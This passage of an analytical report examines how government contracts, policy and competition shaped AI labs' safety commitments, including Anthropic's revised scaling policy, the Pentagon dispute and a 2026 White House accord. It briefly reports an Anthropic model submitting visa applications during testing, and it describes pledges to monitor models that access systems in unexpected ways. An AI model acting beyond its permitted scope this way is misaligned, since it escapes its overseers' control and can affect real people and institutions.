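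The threatened loss is much larger because it includes business with defence contractors. Anthropic told the California court that a full ban could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had an interest in giving a large estimate, but the government didn't rebut its figure of "multiple billions".

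The dispute didn't stop Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $19 billion by early March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*. That increase was a hundred times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Quartz reports that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, while downloads of Claude rose 51% over the same weekend. However, most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses, and from late March Lin's injunction blocked much of the threatened damage.

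A purchasing condition that rewarded safety would have a smaller effect than the threat did. If a $100 million contract brought a lab $30 million in profit, the lab would pay for up to $30 million of extra safety tests to win it. That is about 2% of what Anthropic's safety compute alone would cost in a year, if the rough estimate based on its July figures is right. The condition could have more influence if contractors had to meet it too, or if banks and hospitals copied it into their own contracts.

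A single government contract matters more to a smaller lab. A contract worth 50 million yuan, about $7 million, would equal 7% of Zhipu's 2025 revenue but about 0.01% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. A Chinese ministry that asked for tests of dangerous capabilities could therefore change Zhipu's plans with a contract too small to affect a large American lab.

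## Changes in lab safety commitments around government decisions

Labs have revised their safety commitments several times since 2023, and some have said that politics was part of the reason. Because these changes have dates and stated motives, they are easier to study than safety budgets, which outsiders cannot see. But a lab that drops an expensive commitment has an interest in blaming its rivals or the government, so its explanation needs to be checked against other events at the time.

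### What labs asked for in 2025

The White House invited public comments before it wrote the Action Plan, and several large labs replied in March 2025. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and offered voluntary cooperation with federal testers in return. Google also wanted federal rules to override state ones. Anthropic asked the government to strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips, and help add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027.

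The labs mostly asked for lighter rules and public help with growth. Anthropic's main safety request was for better government testing, which would not have paid for its own safety teams. Parts of the final plan resemble what the labs wanted, including CAISI's testing role and the pressure on states with strict AI rules. The labs' preferences therefore partly shaped the plan, which makes it harder to argue that the plan changed their behavior.

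### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

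On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy and dropped the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The change affects future safeguards. For example, Anthropic had promised to protect more capable models against theft by state-backed hackers. It now only recommends this protection for the industry as a whole.

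A promise to pause can increase safety investment even though it doesn't mention money. Suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $500 million a month, but the required safeguards will take two months longer to finish than the model. If the lab really would wait, spending an extra $200 million to finish the safeguards on time lets it earn $1 billion that it would otherwise lose. If it would release the model anyway, the extra spending earns it nothing. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says the old one had this kind of effect, because complying required it to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons.

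The promise also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this as one of the arguments for the change.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model until it can show that the risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. The company will also delay if all its close rivals have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It makes no such commitment if a careless rival is close behind, which is the most dangerous situation according to the models of racing.

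In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund suggest that it could also have committed to minimum staffing or investment for those goals. That would have made any later crowding out much easier to detect.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. One is that its capability levels proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial of how dangerous they were gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available before such studies could finish. Another is that a company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strongest level of security "currently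 not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

The third reason is an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic says policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, while safety has gained little traction at the federal level. It doesn't blame the Action Plan or any other particular decision. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

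The timing of Anthropic's policy change fits a political explanation. White House officials expected to carry out the Action Plan's policies within six to twelve months of July 2025, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Anthropic changed its policy seven months later, in February 2026. That same month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that Vice President Vance had sought a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

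But a growth plan is different from the absence of a safety law. The plan probably caused Anthropic's decision only if the federal government was otherwise on course to impose safety requirements on the company's rivals, and there is little sign that it was. The Biden administration had also relied on voluntary commitments to test models before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

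Anthropic had also loosened parts of its policy before the Action Plan existed:

| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason | Government decision cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Interval lengthened to six months | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones | None |
| October 2024 | 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities in tests | Effort matching that of likely attackers | Fixed methods become outdated | None |
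| May 2025 | Security rules excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | They excluded all sophisticated or state-backed insiders | The expected threats did not justify more | None |
| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only under conditions that depend on rivals | Unclear levels, political climate, safeguards too hard for one company | A general shift towards competitiveness |

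Anthropic's 1% promise was one of the few by a lab to specify a share of resources, and the company removed it nine months before the Action Plan. Williams and Freund also found that the October 2024 version widened an escape clause. The original let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the new clause let it do so if a rival was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore already conditional on what its competitors did under the previous administration.

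The 2024 revision also added safeguards, so it did not only weaken the policy. But Anthropic narrowed its security rules in May 2025, the same month it first put them into effect, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause before its models reached the higher levels. The pattern suggests that labs revise promises when keeping them is about to become burdensome. This explanation does not depend on a national plan, and it accounts for the earlier changes as well as the latest one.

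### Competitors, investors and the Pentagon

Competition probably influenced Anthropic's decision, but no single rival release explains it. The new policy describes a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones take the lead, but says this "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was acting on a forecast. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers that explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

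A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the change to Anthropic's pause commitment. The company's annualised revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and early March 2026, and investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026. Fast growth could still have made the commitment less attractive, because a pause would lose more sales when more customers are waiting for the next model.

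A planned share offering might have had a similar effect, since a promise to stop developing the main product is awkward to explain to shareholders. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for an offering after a May funding round raised its valuation to $965 billion. The filing came at least three months after the policy change. The company may already have been preparing to go public in February, but the dates alone don't show that this affected the policy.

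The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence of how Anthropic responds to government pressure. The company published its new policy on the day Hegseth gave it an ultimatum over military use, and it refused his demand two days later, at the risk of losing billions of dollars. If the new policy had simply been a concession to Washington, Anthropic would probably have given up its limits on military use too. A more likely explanation for the different decisions is that Anthropic could keep those limits without slowing its research.

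Anthropic's stated reasons also serve its interests. Blaming rivals makes the change look unavoidable, and blaming weak regulation supports its case for more regulation. The reasons could still be true. One test is whether Anthropic restores its promise to pause once a federal rule binds its competitors. Another is whether labs facing stricter governments keep similar promises. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with safety frameworks like Anthropic's and worry that some will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own. If that happens, it would be easy to mistake Anthropic's influence on those companies for the effect of a government plan.

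### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seven months later, the government asked labs to make new promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's four layers of controls and audits had no dates until officials met the companies again on December 3, when SpaceX represented xAI.

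| Layer | Date agreed in December | What Anthropic's policy already included |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on dangerous abilities, alignment and cyberattacks | Roadmap by December 31, minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Tests, filters and monitoring |
| A dedicated safety team | December 31 | An officer responsible for the policy |
| An outside auditor | Hired by December 31 | An outside review of its procedures about once a year |
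| An independent board committee | First meeting by January 31, if possible | Risk reports to the board |

The companies also promised to monitor whether models "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also has no penalties, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

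For the labs with the largest safety programmes, the accord mostly formalises existing work. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices. If a lab hired 20 more safety staff at $1 million each and paid an auditor $10 million a year, the total of $30 million would be about 2% of the rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute. The same sum could be a large increase for a company with a small safety team.

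The accord could have a larger effect if an auditor found a serious fault. Under its terms, the board committee should review the auditor's reports and oversee repairs, so directors would find it harder to claim they hadn't known. Existing controls do fail, as the Hugging Face breach showed. However, a lab chooses and pays its auditor, and could replace one whose conclusions it disliked.

Any rise in safety spending after September would be hard to credit to the accord, because both may have the same cause. Basu describes the agreement as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The government's next step also followed an incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the first action of the new White House task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts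 work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then told labs to report such incidents. OpenAI added its expensive monitoring system in August, before the accord existed.

On the day of the signing that September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it could afford to wait. Altman also had a strong reason to show caution, because The New York Times had just reported that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the breach.

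### Calls to slow down together

Many people in the industry think labs could slow down if they did so together. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. Amodei publicly argued for slowing down in September. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and the letter gathered more than 1,300 signatures.

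In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

The White House and its allies prefer self-regulation. At the accord's launch, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump adviser David Sacks said the signatories were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Axios reported that Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit.

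The charge makes some economic sense. If the required tests cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's recent annualised revenue but half the revenue of a new lab earning $100 million. A law could reduce this disadvantage for smaller labs by exempting them or funding the tests publicly. Supporters' self-interest also can't settle whether the rules are needed, since many opponents would profit from having no rules.

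Other critics think Anthropic uses competition as an excuse. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company", citing its decision to drop the promise to pause and its race to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Anthropic's share prospectus partly supports this criticism. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the industry does. The company also says that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI.

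Anthropic and its critics disagree about what would happen if one lab stopped. Anthropic expects that less careful developers would set the pace and that it would be unable to do useful safety research. Its critics expect a pause to warn the public and make regulation more likely. Williams and Freund take the critics' prediction seriously, though they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. No leading lab has tried a long pause, so the only evidence comes from models, which give different predictions of how far rivals would follow.

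Competition between countries is another obstacle, because an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese lab. Anthropic recommends in its policy that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, and the employees ask in their letter for an international effort. Neither the labs' behaviour nor the American plan shows that national rivalry makes restraint impossible. The four American companies whose leaders support pacing could start with an agreement among themselves, although competition law and mutual suspicion would make that difficult.

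### Chinese pledges and state guidance

Chinese labs made safety promises before the current five-year plan. In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at an international summit in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. The companies promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for severe threats and be open about what the models can do.

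| Date | Labs and research institutes | Government |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments | |
| September 2024 | | First version of the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| December 2024 | 17 companies sign the alliance's commitments | |
| April 2025 | | President Xi calls for risk monitoring and emergency response |
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI publish a framework for managing frontier risks | |
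| March 2026 | | Five-year plan repeats much of Xi's language |

The plan can't have caused pledges that companies made 15 months earlier. Other state guidance might have caused them, since the December commitments came three months after the government's framework and through an alliance with official backing. State guidance is a weaker explanation for Zhipu's promise in Seoul, which came before the framework and which Zhipu made alongside mostly foreign companies. A wish to sell abroad or to be accepted as a leading lab would explain that promise equally well.

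American labs can gain from blaming their government, whereas a Chinese lab that repeats its government's language about risk may win goodwill without changing its research. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* predicts that China will keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, so a lab may also sign a voluntary pledge to prepare for rules it expects. SemiAnalysis found that few Chinese releases come with published safety results, which suggests that the promise of openness has had limited effect.
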